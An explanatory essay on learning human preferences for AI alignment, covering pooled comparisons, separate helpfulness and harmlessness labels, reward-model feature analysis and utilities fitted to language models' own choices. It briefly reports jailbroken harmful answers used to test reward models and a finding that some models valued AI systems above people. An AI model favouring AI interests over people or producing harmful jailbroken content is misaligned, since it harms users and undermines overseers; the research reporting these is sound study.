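Suppose judges compare three answers, A, B and C. In 60% of comparisons they choose the answer they like more, and they rank A first, then B, then C. In the other 40% they choose the answer they consider morally better, and they rank B first, then C, then A. A then beats B 60% of the time and C equally often, while B always beats C.

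Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training on pooled comparisons ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by the sum of their chances of beating each of the others. A gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B gets 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and C gets 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. So B receives the highest score, although most judges pick A over B and most pick A over C.

This happens because, when the loss is at its lowest, the wins that the model predicts for each answer add up to the answer's actual wins. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores have to follow the same order as the win totals. The theorem assumes that judges compare every pair equally often and that the network can give any answer any score. In the example, the best scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C:

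| Comparison | Judges' choices | Prediction from the best single score |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can fit all three rates. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so under the logit rule it must score 0.41 more than each of them. B and C would then have equal scores, and each would win half of the comparisons between them, but the judges always pick B over C.

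A language model trained on these scores would learn to write B. That may be a decent compromise, since B is nobody's last choice, but the result depends on which other answers are in the data. If nobody had written C, A would have the higher score. If the two criteria belong to two groups of people, the larger group could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's total to 0.8, below A's 1.2.

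Pooled comparisons also leave out how much each criterion matters. Suppose A, B and C score 10, 1 and 0 for liking and −2, 0 and −1 for morality. With liking weighted 60% and morality 40%, A has the best average, at 5.2, compared with 0.6 for B. If A instead scores 2 for liking and −10 for morality, it has the worst average, at −2.8. Every judge would make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone, however many it receives. In their example, most users of a college advice chatbot come from rich families and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, even though a few users need them badly.

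### What a bad fit reveals

The misfit in the table is evidence that the judges used more than one criterion, and it appears because they switched between them. If every judge had always added liking and moral concern together, as in the steak example, a single score would fit perfectly. So a good fit is not evidence that judges have only one criterion.

Careless answers can also cause a bad fit, even if everyone has the same single criterion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a person who rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 99% of the time, as one logit score would predict. If judges answer a fifth of the questions at random, these figures fall to 82%, 82% and 89%. An observer would expect the third figure to be 95% given the first two, and might wrongly look for a second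 criterion. Random answers couldn't explain the pattern in the table, though, because B would then have lost some of its comparisons with C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest giving each answer an average and a spread instead of a single score. In the example, B and C could have almost no spread, with B's average slightly above C's. A could have an average 0.25 above theirs and a spread of 1. A then beats each of them about 60% of the time, and B nearly always beats C. A's wide spread indicates that its value depends on hidden context. A cautious developer could rank answers by how good they are in the worst 1% of cases, which would put A last.

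According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), comparisons alone can't determine these averages and spreads, because the predictions stay the same if we add the same amount to every average, or multiply every average and spread by the same positive number. Asking two more questions about each answer, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent, solves this. If we set the standard for acceptable at 0 and for excellent at 1, an answer judged acceptable 84% of the time and excellent 50% of the time has an average and a spread of 1. We can then estimate how much judgements of an answer vary, but not whether they vary because of taste, ethics or something else.

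### Asking about each criterion separately

The most direct remedy is to tell judges which criterion to use and keep a record of it. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset does this. For half of its comparisons, judges picked the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested whether the models gave a higher score to a safe answer or to a "jailbroken" one, meaning a harmful answer that a user had obtained with a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. They also tested how often the models agreed with judges about which of two answers was more helpful:

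| Training data and method | Scored the jailbroken answer higher | Agreed with judges on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a spread, ranked by the worst 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The harmlessness model did no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so the two halves of the data contain quite different information. A model trained on both halves often preferred a helpful but harmful answer. Ranking by the worst 1% cut this rate by nearly half without any record of which criterion each judgement used, though the rate remained far above the harmlessness model's.

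They also calculated how much of the variation in utility the answers explain, with the rest due to hidden context. When they described each answer's utility by an average and a spread, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. We would expect this drop if the pooled data mix two criteria. But a more flexible version of the method gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone. A developer with unlabelled data and a share of 0.53 would have nothing to compare it with, and so couldn't tell whether the judges had used two criteria or disagreed about one.

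Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early method that kept helpfulness and harm separate throughout training. It trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on judgements of harm, then looks for the most helpful behaviour whose expected cost stays below a limit. Developers can therefore change the limit without collecting new judgements. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 and 2026 that collects separate feedback on each objective, as well as a method that asks for judgements under a stated weighting of the objectives.

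When judges give separate labels, whoever writes their instructions names the components. The names "helpful" and "harmless" don't quite correspond to liking and moral concern. HH-RLHF, for example, groups honesty, a moral quality, with helpfulness. A judge may also mark an answer as harmful because it breaks the instructions, whatever her own view. Her label is then more like Krupka and Weber's norm ratings than a report of her own conscience. To measure her likes and moral concerns, developers would have to ask her separately what she enjoyed reading and what she thought was right.

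### Finding directions without labels

Separate labels cost money, and most existing datasets record only an overall choice. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to split such choices after the fact. Before a reward model gives an answer its score, it represents the answer as a list of a few thousand numbers. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so one set of weights stands for one preference. Luo and colleagues look for many sets of weights:

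1. For each comparison, subtract the numbers for the rejected answer from the numbers for the chosen one.
2. Find the direction in which these differences vary most. Then find the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. This is principal component analysis.
3. Use each direction as a separate reward model, in whichever of its two orientations fits.
4. For a new user, take a few of her choices and give more weight to the directions that predict them best.

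They applied this to 550,000 comparisons, some judged by people and some by a GPT model, and tested the first 100 directions on benchmarks that other researchers had divided by topic. With a small reward model based on Google's Gemma, one direction ranked the preferred answer higher in 96% of the comparisons about humour, compared with 69% for an ordinary single score. Another was the most accurate of the hundred on both storytelling and linguistic creativity.

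They then adapted the weights to each of five topics, using five examples per topic. Average accuracy rose from 71% with the single score to 90%. But when they used 100 random directions instead of principal components, accuracy reached 77% or 85%, depending on how they drew the directions. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from having many directions to choose from, whatever those directions represent. Principal components had a clear but smaller advantage over random directions.

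The directions take their names from labels chosen by the people who built the benchmarks. A direction counts as the humour direction because it did well on examples labelled "humor". Luo and colleagues did not examine each direction by hand, and they acknowledge that one could represent a harmful preference. Safety was the topic closest to a moral concern. No direction from the small model beat the ordinary score on safety, and one of the two that came closest was also the best direction for general chat.

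These directions need not be likes and moral concerns, for two reasons. The first is that they describe how the answers differ more than what the judges cared about. If every judge had picked the other answer, step 2 would have found the same directions, because reversing a difference doesn't change the line it lies on. The judges' preferences come in through the reward model that supplies the numbers, and again when a new user's choices set the weights. If no two answers in the data differed in cruelty, no direction would represent cruelty, even if every judge objected to it.

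The second reason is that principal components are always uncorrelated, while liking and moral concern often go together. Suppose we could measure both exactly, answers varied equally in each, and the two had a correlation of 0.6 because people tend to enjoy answers they approve of. The first component would be the sum of liking and morality, with 80% of the variation, and the second would be their difference, with the other 20%. The first would separate good answers from bad, and the second would separate charming but unkind answers from dull but decent ones, so neither would measure liking or moral concern alone. If the correlation were zero, any two perpendicular directions would fit equally well, and the method would find liking and morality only by chance. It would find them reliably only if they were uncorrelated and answers varied more in one than in the other.

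### Describing the features that judges reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish "measurable preferences", the ways in which the two answers in a dataset's pairs differ, from "expressed preferences", the differences that predict the judges' choices. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns 32 features for each dataset and describes each pair of answers with about four of them. A language model, GPT-5, then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep it only if the results match the feature. Finally, they use logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length.

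The study covered seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as an ordinary reward model did. In one dataset, some judges had explained their choices in writing. Another language model matched 60% of these explanations to at least one of the active features, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. This is decent evidence that the features are related to judges' reasons, though people often give poor accounts of why they chose something.

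Some of the features sound moral, but what they reveal about the judges is often unclear:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14% |
| LMArena | refuses the user's request | −31% |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
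| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34% |

In the last row, the judges were probably rejecting irrelevant advice rather than showing little concern for the environment. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request, and 75% of the judges placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to mark down sustainability when it matters.

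The refusals on LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, are harder to interpret. Movva and colleagues found that the strongest examples were correct refusals of toxic requests, and that the other answer was often unsafe. A visitor who voted against a refusal may have enjoyed the unsafe answer, disliked being lectured, or believed that a chatbot should not decide what adults may read. The last reason is a moral concern, though not the one Movva and colleagues wanted to protect. They treated the votes as mistakes and reversed up to 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the corrected data picked the right answer in 46% of safety tests, up from 9%; guessing would give 25%. They used the features to find the votes, but had to make their own moral judgement that the votes were wrong.

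Here the language model names the components. In a similar project, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o described one feature as "ethical considerations", covering privacy, respect and responsible communication. Even if accurate, this describes the text, whereas liking and moral concern are a judge's attitudes towards the text. She can have both towards the same feature. For example, she may laugh at the joke about the groom's first wife and also think it wrong. The regression gives the joke a single weight that sums the two effects, so the steak problem applies to each feature as well.

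Comparing judges helps a little in telling likes from moral concerns. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varied from judge to judge in the Community Alignment data. Judges varied by far the most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. We would expect likes to vary in this way, but people also disagree about ethics, so variation alone can't establish that a preference is a like.

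### Letting judges say that they can't compare

Drago and colleagues change the question instead of the analysis. Their judges may say that the first option is better, that the second is better, that the two are equally good, or that they can't be compared. A judge gives the last answer when her criteria conflict, so it contains information that a forced choice would lose. For two criteria, let the first option's advantage be l in liking and m in morality. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

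first is better: (l + m) / 2
second is better: −(l + m) / 2
equally good: α
can't be compared: γ × |l − m| / √2 + β

Here γ is how readily conflict leads her to say that she can't compare the options, and α and β set how often she gives the last two answers in general. If we ask the two women from the restaurant to compare steak with lentils, and set α to 0.1, β to −2 and γ to 1, their answers would be:

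| | Steak is better | Lentils are better | Equally good | Can't be compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes meat (l = −2, m = 0) | 8% | 57% | 23% | 12% |
| Objects to killing (l = +1, m = −3) | 6% | 42% | 17% | 35% |

When they state a preference, both women prefer lentils 88% of the time. But the woman who objects to killing says nearly three times as often as the other that she can't compare the dishes, and someone who saw only her orders would not learn this.

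This narrows the possible splits without settling on one. A woman with a liking of −3 and a moral concern of +1 would give the same answers as the woman who objects to killing, because the two criteria are interchangeable in the formula. A woman with a liking of 0 and a moral concern of −2 would also give those answers if her γ were 2. Drago and colleagues prove that with two criteria these are the only ambiguities left. An observer may still have swapped the criteria or scaled the gap between them, in the same way for every option, but he can no longer shift value between them one option at a time, as the function f allowed. The proof assumes that each criterion is a weighted sum of known features and that the comparisons are varied enough. With three or more criteria, infinitely many sets of criteria fit the same answers, and only their sum is certain.

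Even with perfect data, then, the labels have to come from another source. The result also depends on judges using the fourth answer only for real conflicts, not when they are tired or find the question unclear. Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulated grid world, and whether people use the answer this way is worth testing.

Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) also show how much an observer can learn from more detailed answers. In *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, they question two people together without knowing who gave which answer. In their example, they ask what price would make an electric car with a range of 400 kilometres as attractive as one that costs 30,000 euros and has a range of 200 kilometres. One person says 34,000 euros and the other 43,000. After ten such questions, there are 512 ways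 to divide the answers between two people. Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite number of well-chosen questions can still identify what both people value, if their answers are exact and their values have a known, fairly simple form. Some questions reveal how each person trades price against range within a small interval. Others cross from one interval into the next to show which answers belong to the same person.

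If a judge had two criteria and reported an exact answer for each, the same procedure could separate the criteria without a record of which one produced each answer. But real judges make mistakes, and asking which of two responses is better, as is usual, gives far less information than asking for a price. The procedure also wouldn't identify what the criteria were.

### Fitting a utility to a language model's own choices

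Training on human judgements affects what language models choose when asked. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied the methods of revealed preference to the models themselves. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. Their procedure uses about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

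Mazeika and colleagues fitted an average utility and a spread for every outcome to each model's choices, then tested the fit on pairs they had held back. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the more frequent choice in 92% of these pairs, compared with 50% for simulated random answers. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. A linear formula could also predict the larger models' utilities from their internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense, and report troubling cases in which a model valued AI systems above people.

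The fit is good evidence that the choices are orderly and that an observer can predict new ones, but it is little evidence of how many criteria lie behind them. Suppose a model went by liking in 60% of its answers and by morality in 40%, as the judges did with A, B and C. Its more frequent choices would be A over B, A over C and B over C. A single ranking predicts all three, so the model would score 100% on this test. GPT-4o gave its more frequent answer about 90% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the switching model, which is stronger evidence against such switching. But if a model combined several criteria in the same way every time, its choices would be perfectly orderly and would reveal only the total.

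The forced choice also hides conflict. A model that would otherwise answer that it can't compare two outcomes has to choose "A" or "B", and if it does so consistently, the utilities will show a clear preference. Adding Drago and colleagues' fourth answer would be useful here.

The meaning of the total is also unclear. A model might put the discovery of a new particle above 5,000 dollars for itself because something in the network favours scientific progress, or because training taught it that a good assistant gives unselfish answers. It may not like anything, in which case the label "like" doesn't apply. Its answers about imaginary outcomes also may not match what it does when it can act.

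Mazeika and colleagues then change a model's utilities to match the values of a citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced political bias in new situations too. This is useful, and it didn't require knowing what the utilities consisted of. But how far such a change carries over to other choices depends on which part of the utilities changed. Suppose a model gives a high utility to AI systems owning property, and retraining lowers it. The new utility would be the same whether the retraining weakened a general preference for AI systems over people or only taught the model which answer people approve of on property. In the first case, the model would also choose differently about shutting a system down, while in the second, that choice might not change.

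## Modelling evaluation and trade-off as separate steps

Most of the methods so far assume a rule for combining likes with moral concerns, usually addition, and then estimate the parts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling how people combine them as well. Their scheme, "Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide", divides a decision into three stages. A person first evaluates her options, with a separate procedure for each way of judging them. She then combines the evaluations into a ranking as far as she can (commensuration). Finally, she acts on the ranking.

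Few researchers who try to align AI systems with human values make these distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

### One decision in three stages

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses a scene from an earlier experiment with people. Someone has baked a cake and asks a person who knows a lot about baking how it tasted. That person has privately rated the cake from one to five stars, and now has to say something. Suppose that Nora gave the cake one star and is considering four replies. She evaluates each by how pleasant it would make the rest of the evening and by how honest it is:

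| Reply | Pleasantness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| "It was amazing" | 4 | −3 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 0 | −1 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | −1 | −2 |
| "It was terrible" | −3 | 0 |

"It wasn't amazing" is true, but it loses a point for leaving out how bad the cake was.

What comes next depends on how she combines the two scores:

- If she adds them with equal weights, "It was amazing" comes first, with a total of 1.
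- If honesty has strict priority, she picks the most honest reply and uses pleasantness only to break ties. She says "It was terrible".
- If she sets a limit and rejects anything below −2 for honesty, she picks the most pleasant reply that remains, "It wasn't amazing".
- If she can't weigh honesty against pleasantness at all, she can still reject "It wasn't terrible", because "It wasn't amazing" is better in both respects. She has no ranking of the other three.

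In the last stage, she gives the reply she ranked first. If she has no ranking, she still has to say something, so she may pick any of the three or change the subject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that people go through every stage each time. Someone who has told the truth for years may do it from habit.

An observer who hears only her reply can't tell which rule she used. "It wasn't amazing" also has the highest weighted sum if honesty counts between two and three times as much as pleasantness. If honesty counts more than three times as much, "It was terrible" has the highest sum, and strict priority gives the same answer. Other scenes can help tell the rules apart. Suppose the baker is Nora's boss, and praise scores 9 for pleasantness instead of 4. She will lie this time if she weighs honesty 2.5 times as much as pleasantness, but not if she has a limit.

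### Thick concepts

Philosophers distinguish thin concepts from thick ones. Li (2026) explains in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that thin concepts such as "good" and "bad" evaluate something while hardly describing it, whereas thick concepts such as "honest" and "cruel" both describe and evaluate. If we call Nora's praise dishonest, we mean that she doesn't believe it and that this counts against it. "Preference" is a thin concept. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, it can refer to a tendency to choose something, to liking it, or to judging it best overall. If we say that a woman prefers lentils to steak, we could mean any of these.

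Applying a thick concept can take some calculation. To judge whether an action is helpful, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brings them closer to doing it. To judge whether an action could be a rule for everyone, we have to work out what would happen if everyone did it, which van Leeuwen and Alger's formula calculates for money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore object to treating such concepts as simple features of an option that can be read off directly, like its price.

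Thick concepts help with labelling. If a researcher scores each reply for honesty before estimating honesty's weight, he already has a name for the component. But he can't tell from the name alone whether the component is a like or a moral concern. Nora may tell the truth because she thinks lying is wrong or because she blushes when she lies. And some thick concepts can express either a like or a moral concern, as "disgusting" could when meat consumers used it to describe the transport of sheep.

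Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that software could in principle learn these concepts from behaviour by working backwards from decisions through the three stages. But they doubt that decisions alone contain enough information. If Nora avoids certain statements, their common feature could be dishonesty, rudeness or the risk of being caught out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply the missing meanings, since these models seem to have learned from human writing how people use evaluative words. They would build that knowledge into a more structured model of a person, because they think language models alone are poor models of people.

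### Testing the language models

This suggestion works only if a language model can judge one kind of value without letting another affect the result. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested this for moral, grammatical and economic value. It used 17 sentences about good and bad actions, each written in four versions with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and 0.40 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave −3.77 to an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to another about spending retirement savings on clean water for poor villages.

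In another test, the scene included an object such as a watch, and the model had to rate its economic value. GPT-5.4 Nano's ratings correlated at 0.61 with the object's actual price and at 0.46 with the morality of what the person in the scene had done. Its moral ratings were accurate, so the distortion went only from morality to the other two kinds of value. The large commercial models mostly kept the three kinds separate. Cho and colleagues also reduced the problem in some smaller models by changing the models' internal activity during the task. When they reversed the part of that activity that represented morality, the correlation between Qwen's economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

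Cho and colleagues did not test ratings of enjoyment, but the same distortion in those ratings would make it harder to separate likes from moral concerns. The diner finds steak 2 points tastier than lentils but 3 points worse morally, with weights of 0.5 on taste and 1 on morality. Suppose a language model supplies the scores and, because of the killing, rates steak only 0.5 points tastier. The observer can still learn from the risotto, which raises no moral issue, that the weight on taste is 0.5. The observer will then estimate her liking for steak at 0.25 instead of +1, and her moral concern at −2.25 instead of −3.

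Even an accurate language model would supply the common meaning of a word, which Nora may not share. She might think a white lie about a cake isn't dishonest. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that asks people for their own criteria. A language model interviews them about a difficult case, such as what ChatGPT should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing the words. Whether the words are kind counts as a value, but a slogan such as "pro-life" doesn't, and neither does a criterion that only serves some further goal. The researcher gets names for values from the people themselves, but a person may sincerely name kindness and still give it little weight, so the researcher would also need to see that person's choices. The paper describes the wider approach as "still mostly theoretical",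 with few existing implementations.

### When different rules predict the same choices

AI developers already use more than one rule for combining judgements. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that the people who judged answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, were asked to consider whether the answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but training reduced their judgements to a single reward. It contrasts this with a proposal called "personalisation within bounds", which would let users adapt a model to their tastes unless that broke certain community values or rules. Those values and rules act as a limit, like the one on harm in Safe RLHF.

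A limit and a penalty differ in principle, but they often lead to the same choices. Suppose that a man thinks it wrong to eat meat, and that no meat dish he ever sees would add more than 5 to his pleasure. If his moral concern is a penalty of 6, meat always has a negative total. If he has an absolute prohibition, he doesn't consider meat at all. Either way, as long as he always picks the best option, he never orders it. The two would differ only if someone offered him a dish worth more than 6, or if his choices were noisy:

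| Pleasure that meat would add | Penalty of 6, always picks the best | Penalty of 6, logit rule | Absolute prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 1% | never |
| 3 | never | 5% | never |
| 5 | never | 27% | never |
| 7 | always | 73% | never |

Under the logit rule, a man with a penalty gives in more often as the temptation grows. A man with a prohibition would lapse only by accident, such as by misreading the menu, and should do so about as often for a dull dish as for a delicious one. But if the man with the penalty is five times as consistent as the table assumes, he will order even the most tempting dish less than 1% of the time, and an observer would need hundreds of dinners to notice a pattern.

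The observer could also offer money to raise the temptation above 6. But a large payment adds new moral considerations, because the man could give the money to an animal charity.

Small risks may be a better test. Suppose a soup would add 0.5 to his pleasure but has a 1% chance of containing meat stock. With a penalty of 6, the risk subtracts only 0.06, so he should order the soup. If he refuses, his penalty must be above 50, assuming that he multiplies penalties by probabilities. Refusing would show that his moral concern is very large, but not that it is absolute. If he orders the soup, he may still have an absolute prohibition that applies only to meat he knows about.

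A weighted sum can reproduce strict priority on any menu with a finite number of dishes. If the dishes differ by at most 5 in liking, and any moral difference between them is at least 1, then every moral weight above 5 gives the same ranking as strict priority. No utility function can reproduce strict priority if both scores can take any value on a continuous scale. Each moral score would need its own separate range of utilities to represent the different likings, and the number line can't hold that many separate ranges.

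### The case for one total

These examples suggest an argument for keeping total utility. Whatever happens in Nora's mind, she gives only one reply, and predicting it requires knowing which option she ranks highest. This is true even if she changes the subject, because that is also an option she ranked above the rest.

A total is also compact, since it takes one number for each option instead of an answer for every pair, and the numbers can be used to predict choices that nobody has observed yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that utility functions are useful largely for these reasons, noting that a bare list of comparisons takes up a lot of space and gives little guidance in new situations.

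One can also test it. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, prove that three conditions are enough to give every option a single score:

- The order in which two options appear doesn't affect the choice between them.
- How often a person picks A over B, and B over C, determines how often she picks A over C.
- For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that produces that probability.

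The chance of picking one option over another then depends only on the difference between their scores. If changes to different features also combine without affecting one another, the score is a sum with one term for each feature. The hiring manager whose choices went in a circle would break at least one of these conditions, and so would anyone with an absolute prohibition, because scores of this kind never give a probability of exactly 0.

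Using a total doesn't commit the researcher to a theory of morality either. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that a utility function can describe someone who isn't a utilitarian, such as a person who gives less priority to patients who have behaved badly in the past. The function can have separate terms for pleasantness and honesty, so it can keep likes distinct from moral concerns. On this view, researchers erred by recording only the sum, and they can correct this while still using totals.

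### Values that resist ranking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this argument but object that a total assumes people can always weigh their values against each other. They draw on the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Ruth Chang, who argue that two things can be good in such different ways that neither is better. Their own example is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she may well become very poor, and moving to a country where she would be secure but have no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal.

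One way to check whether the two lives are equally good is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose she would get an extra 50 dollars a year in the secure country. If the two lives had been exactly equal, she would now prefer that one. If she is still torn, they weren't equal. Chang calls options like these "on a par", meaning that a person can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

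The logit rule would fit her choices poorly. Asked repeatedly, she might pick the secure country over the democracy half the time, with or without the extra money. But she would nearly always pick the secure country with the money over the same country without it. If she does so 99% of the time, the rule implies that the money adds about 4.6 to the country's utility, and that she should also pick the secure country with the money over the democracy 99% of the time.

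A defender of total utility can reasonably reply that the person may not know how much she would mind losing her political freedom, but she would mind it equally with or without the 50 dollars. Her uncertainty therefore affects the comparison with the democracy but cancels out when she compares the two versions of the secure country. A total with this shared uncertainty fits all her choices. Someone who believes in incomparable values can answer that the person might know everything about both lives and still be torn, but her choices won't show which explanation is right.

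There is some evidence that people's rankings have gaps. According to Li, about half the participants in a study by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that incomplete preferences occur. But the study was about decisions under uncertainty, so it doesn't show that moral values in particular are hard to rank. Offering people the "can't be compared" answer that Drago and colleagues proposed would test this more directly.

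If an assistant acting on her behalf uses a total and the two countries score the same, it can treat her as indifferent and pick either. An assistant that can represent a gap in the ranking can recognise that the choice is hard and ask her. One way to represent a gap is to give each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. An option worth 2 to 6 and another worth 3 to 5 are then unranked, but an option worth at least 7 is better than both.

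### The reasons behind a value

Another objection is that a total doesn't show why a person values something. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who puts career before relationships. She may do so out of ambition or because of social pressure, and her choices are the same either way. They add that if one group ranks free speech above limits on harmful speech and another does the reverse, the rankings make this look like a difference in taste, although each side has reasons that the other could answer.

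They also argue that a researcher needs some theory of values before he can choose his questions. To find out whether someone values integrity, he might ask whether she would keep a promise under pressure or tell a painful truth. He can't know these are the right questions unless he already understands what integrity is.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes a more specific complaint. People value many things only because they lead to something else. Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. A system that learns rewards from behaviour might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu, or to predict what else she might do about it. He proposes that the value of an outcome o is:

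V(o) = r(o) + the sum, over every other outcome x that o affects, of Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value a person places on o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much better or worse she expects things to be, with respect to x, if o happens than if it doesn't. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and dislikes the injection, which gives being vaccinated an r of −3. She believes the vaccine will cut her risk of flu from 10% to 2%. The impact is 8% of 100, or 8, so being vaccinated is worth 8 − 3 = 5 to her. If she learns that this year's vaccine cuts the risk only to 9%, the impact falls to 1, the total falls to −2 and she stays at home. An observer who had recorded only the original 5 could not have predicted that she would change her mind.

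The woman who likes steak but objects to killing could have a moral concern of this kind. Suppose she believes that each steak she orders raises the chance of another animal's death by 10 percentage points, and she values that death at −30. Her moral concern about ordering steak is then −3. If a friend offers her a steak that he would otherwise throw away, no further animal will die, so her objection disappears and she picks it over lentils 73% of the time. Another woman has the same −3 because she thinks eating an animal is disrespectful whatever the consequences. She picks the leftover steak only 12% of the time. An observer who had correctly separated liking from moral concern would still need to know why each woman objects in order to predict her choice about the leftover steak.

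De Font-Reaulx argues that this structure lets us predict values that people have never had a chance to show. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values. He offers an argument and a formula but no experiment.

He also claims that a utility function cannot represent someone valuing one thing because of another. That is true if we assign a utility directly to being vaccinated or ordering steak, but it is less convincing if we assign utilities to what a person cares about for its own sake, such as illness or an animal's death, and model her beliefs separately, as standard expected utility theory does. His formula is close to this. But her choices then depend on her beliefs as well, which makes them harder to interpret. If she starts ordering steak, she may care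 less about animals or may have decided that one order makes no difference. Van Leeuwen and Alger dealt with this problem by asking people what they believed.

A utility with named features therefore answers several of the objections. It can keep likes and moral concerns separate, and with a model of beliefs it can include values derived from other values. It can also use thick concepts, because a feature can be the result of any calculation, including one about what would happen if everyone did the same. But it doesn't explain why Nora gives honesty 2.5 times the weight of pleasantness, or what argument might change her mind. And if she can't rank two options, giving each a single number will hide the fact that she can't.

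### How people combine moral considerations

To find out how people combine considerations, Cousins and colleagues used data from 55 participants who had each decided, for many pairs of patients, which one should get a kidney. The patients differed in respects such as how many dependents they had, how many years of life they would gain and how much they drank. The participants gained nothing from their answers, so their own enjoyment probably played little part. But this doesn't fully settle which considerations were likes and which were moral concerns. Someone who ranks heavy drinkers lower may think heavy drinkers deserve a kidney less, or may just dislike them.

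Cousins and colleagues fitted a model that first converts each fact into a score and then combines the scores. The first step can represent shortcuts people have described using. One of their simulated participants gives a patient a point for gaining more years of life than the other, a point for having any dependents and a point for having waited more than six years. The participant usually chooses the patient with more points. A patient with one child and a patient with five each get one point for dependents, whereas a standard weighted sum would give the second patient five times as much credit.

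This table shows how often three of the models predicted choices that Cousins and colleagues had held back:

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-step model was clearly better only for the simulated participants, whom Cousins and colleagues had designed to use shortcuts. For real people, it predicted choices about as well as a weighted sum, but it may describe them better. In the model of one participant, having any dependents mattered far more than how many, and years of life gained mattered only when a patient had none. The weighted sum captured neither pattern, though it predicted this person's choices almost as well (76% compared with 78%). Cousins and colleagues say that user studies still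 need to check how useful such descriptions are.

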